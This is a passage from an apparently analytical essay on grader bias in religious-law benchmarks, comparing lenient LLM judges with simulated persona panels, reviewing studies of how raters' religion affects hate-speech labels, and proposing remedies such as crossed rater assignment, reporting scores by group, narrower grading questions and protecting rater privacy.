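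The automatic judges gave a higher score than the average of the five personas on 1,551 items (92.3%). Over all the items, they were 8.98 points higher on average, on a scale of 100. The difference was largest in the setting that asked for a comparison of Christian views, and it is big enough to change one of the benchmark's conclusions. The last column below subtracts the difference from the judges' average:

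| Setting | Judges' average | Judges higher by | Approximate panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 87.2 | 6.5 | 80.6 |
| Guided | 91.1 | 9.0 | 82.1 |
| With tradition | 90.9 | 8.1 | 82.8 |
| With comparison | 89.0 | 12.3 | 76.7 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the personas scored 30 scenarios while the judges' averages cover the whole benchmark. The judges rated the comparison replies about two points above the raw ones, but the simulated panel would apparently have rated them about four points below. The guided setting's advantage would also shrink, from 4.0 points to about 1.5. Chao acknowledges that the judges may have inflated this advantage.

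In the model above, these figures measure leniency and don't measure b. To estimate b, we would need to know, for instance, whether the Catholic persona gave higher marks than the Baptist one to replies that follow Catholic teaching. Chao doesn't report the personas' scores separately, but all five marked the same replies, so the existing data could provide at least a first estimate.

The personas' scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.882 for theological and pastoral quality and 0.886 for whether a reply referred the user to suitable help. This may be partly because many scenarios reward a fair description of several traditions, and a Baptist and a Catholic can agree on whether a description is fair. The personas may also have changed the tone of GPT-5.4's comments more than its marks. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

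The judges also recorded only 31 faults that the personas missed, while the personas recorded 1,528 that the judges missed, including 177 cases of glossing over a disagreement and 162 of overstating the standing of one denomination's view. A member of a neglected tradition might well notice such faults, but a model instructed to act as a strict theologian may complain more often whether or not its complaints are justified.

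No human reviewers took part. Both sets of marks came from language models, which overlap with the models under test. GPT-5.4 was one of the 14 models tested, and a smaller version of it was one of the three judges. Chao calls the exercise a preliminary check and plans to recruit three to five ministers, theologians or chaplains from evangelical, Catholic and mainline Protestant traditions. That would be an improvement, but with only one or two people per tradition, it would be hard to distinguish a Catholic view from the habits of one Catholic reviewer.

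### Human raters and religion

Better evidence about human raters comes from research on hate speech. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels that 8,472 people had given to 39,565 social media posts. The raters had also reported their religion and other personal characteristics. For each group, the researchers compared its labels with everyone else's labels on the same posts, using two measures:

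prevalence = posts labelled differently / all posts

intensity = (harsher − milder) / (harsher + milder)

"Harsher" is the number of posts on which the group saw more hate than the others did, and "milder" is the number on which it saw less. Suppose religious and other raters label 30 of 100 posts differently, with the religious raters harsher on 20 and milder on 10. Prevalence is then 30 / 100 = 0.30, and intensity is (20 − 10) / 30 = 0.33.

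Giorgi and colleagues found that religious raters tended to see more hate than others and that atheists tended to see less. There is no correct answer to compare the ratings with, so this doesn't show which group was right. They also tested whether people are more sensitive to attacks on their own group, which is the closest equivalent of b. Of the 29 groups they could test, 16 rated such attacks significantly differently from other raters, ten more harshly and six more mildly. Most of the effects were small, with an intensity of 0.25 or less, but Mormon raters were among the exceptions.

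Some pairs of groups often disagreed, though neither group scored consistently more harshly than the other. The level of agreement, whether high or low, is therefore not a reliable sign of whether scores are biased.

The same researchers tested whether simulated raters behave like real ones. They gave a small open model, SOLAR, the recorded characteristics of each rater and had it label the same posts. Of the 1,950 combinations of rater group and target group, 900 (46%) showed a significant difference among the human raters, but only 65 (3.3%) did among the simulated raters. Where both showed a difference, the human and simulated intensities were almost uncorrelated (−0.105). Three other small models gave similar results.

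These models are far weaker than GPT-5.4, which may be better at playing a Baptist or a Catholic. But if simulated people differ less than real ones, Chao's five personas would agree closely even where real clergy would not, and checking this requires real reviewers.

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on data with disagreeing labels, includes a much smaller dataset with more direct evidence about Muslim raters. Three Muslim immigrants in Britain and a control group of three other people labelled each of its 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. All six agreed on 69% of the tweets. Whenever each group was unanimous but the two groups disagreed, the Muslim raters labelled the tweet hateful and the control group did not.

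Each group was unanimous on those tweets, so a researcher who had hired only one group would have seen no disagreement. The result can't be attributed to religion alone, because the Muslim raters were also immigrants and the tweets were about immigration. Personal differences could also have affected the result, since each group had three people.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, found less difference between groups. They recruited 104 people to rate deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had relevant personal experience, which for religion meant belonging to a religious minority. These raters felt the posts were more relevant to their own identity (3.38 against 2.97 out of 5), but their ratings of harm did not differ significantly from the others' (p = 0.61). Those figures combine all three subjects, and only 24 people rated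 the posts about religion, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

In the same experiment, some raters first discussed their own experiences with a chatbot and received a written summary to keep beside them. They rated the posts as more harmful than the control group did (3.12 against 2.78) and agreed with one another even less (alpha of 0.066 against 0.111). How much a rater's background affects scores may therefore depend on whether the task brings it to mind. A benchmark builder who opens the instructions with "As a Hanafi scholar, assess this answer" could increase the bias they are trying to measure.

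Individual differences also affect scores. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), 17,280 Americans rated online comments for toxicity, and no single characteristic or experience explained their ratings. Adjusting existing toxicity filters to each person's ratings improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with only 22% for adjusting them to demographic groups. If jurists are similar, a grader's school will explain some of the variation in marks but leave much of it unexplained.

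None of these studies tests religious law. People who rate hateful posts are judging harm, and their religion usually hasn't taught them what rating to give. Jurists learn different rulings depending on their school of law, so b could be considerably larger for them. On the other hand, jurists who regard all four Sunni schools as legitimate may give full marks to rulings they don't follow themselves.

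### Reducing the bias

The easiest remedy is to record the affiliation of everyone who writes, approves or grades answers. The record has to be specific, because "Muslim" would describe both raters in the worked example. It should also separate the school a person follows from the schools they have studied. Even then, a simple form can record someone's background incorrectly. In the religion part of Munir and colleagues' study, five of the 12 people recruited as having no relevant experience later reported direct personal experience of the subject.

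Recording raters' affiliations makes crossed assignment possible, in which raters from every school grade the same answers, though recording them doesn't remove bias. Builders can do this for just part of a benchmark. For SAHM, a jurist from each of the four Sunni schools could grade one model's replies to the 289 disputed questions, which would take only 1,156 marks.

Crossed assignment needs several raters per school, because a single Hanafi jurist may have unusual preferences. Suppose jurists of the same school vary in how strongly they favour their school's answers, with a standard deviation of two points. With one jurist from each of two schools, the estimate of b would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points, almost as large as the b of 3 in the example. With eight from each, the margin would be about one point. Having the original two jurists grade more answers would help little,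 because they would bring the same preferences to each one.

Builders should also report the scores by rater group. In the worked example, the balanced average of 7 for both answers is fair, but it hides that Hanafi raters gave them 9 and 6 while Hanbali raters gave them 5 and 8. A developer building a chatbot for Hanafi users would need the Hanafi scores. For that purpose, b is useful information about what those users accept. It is an error only if the benchmark presents the scores as a measure of whether an answer is correct.

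Changing the question put to raters may achieve more than any of these measures. If the builder asks "Does this state the Hanafi view?" instead of "Is this right?", the Hanbali rater can give the Hanafi answer full marks without agreeing with it. This wording also works for approving an answer key, since the reviewer must then check that each ruling is attributed to the right school.

Sachdeva and Boudol's results offer some indirect support for narrower questions. Their nine language models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but generally labelled comments as dehumanising or as calling for violence less readily than expected. The models seem to have applied the specific items more literally, whereas a broad question leaves more room for a rater's own standards. Researchers could test this for religious law by asking the same jurists both questions about the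 same replies. If b fell from 3 to nearly 0 with the narrower question, most of the bias would have come from asking raters for a verdict.

The Hanbali rater must know Hanafi law well enough to answer the narrower question, and raters may still disagree about which opinion represents the school, as with sharecropping. Raters also can't use this question to assess advice. Whether a Shafi'i pilgrim with a flight to catch should follow the Hanafi ruling depends partly on what is best for her, and a jurist's affiliation may affect the answer however the builder words the question.

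All the remedies that depend on knowing raters' religion put their privacy at risk. Raters may not want an employer, a family member or a government to know that they are a Shi'i, a convert or an atheist. Removing names may not be enough to protect them when the group is small. The Brexit dataset, for example, gives an identifier and a group label for each of its six raters, so anyone who knew who took part could tell that a set of labels came from one of three people. Specialists in Islamic law would be even easier to identify from their school, profession and country.

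Kumar and colleagues let raters decline every demographic question, which is a sensible minimum. In a religious-law benchmark, however, the raters who decline may belong to the small or persecuted groups whose views are hardest to find. A builder could keep individual records private and publish only group averages, leaving out any group with fewer than, say, five raters. Asking raters which school's law they are qualified to check would be less intrusive than asking what they believe, and would be enough for the question "Does this state the Hanafi view?"
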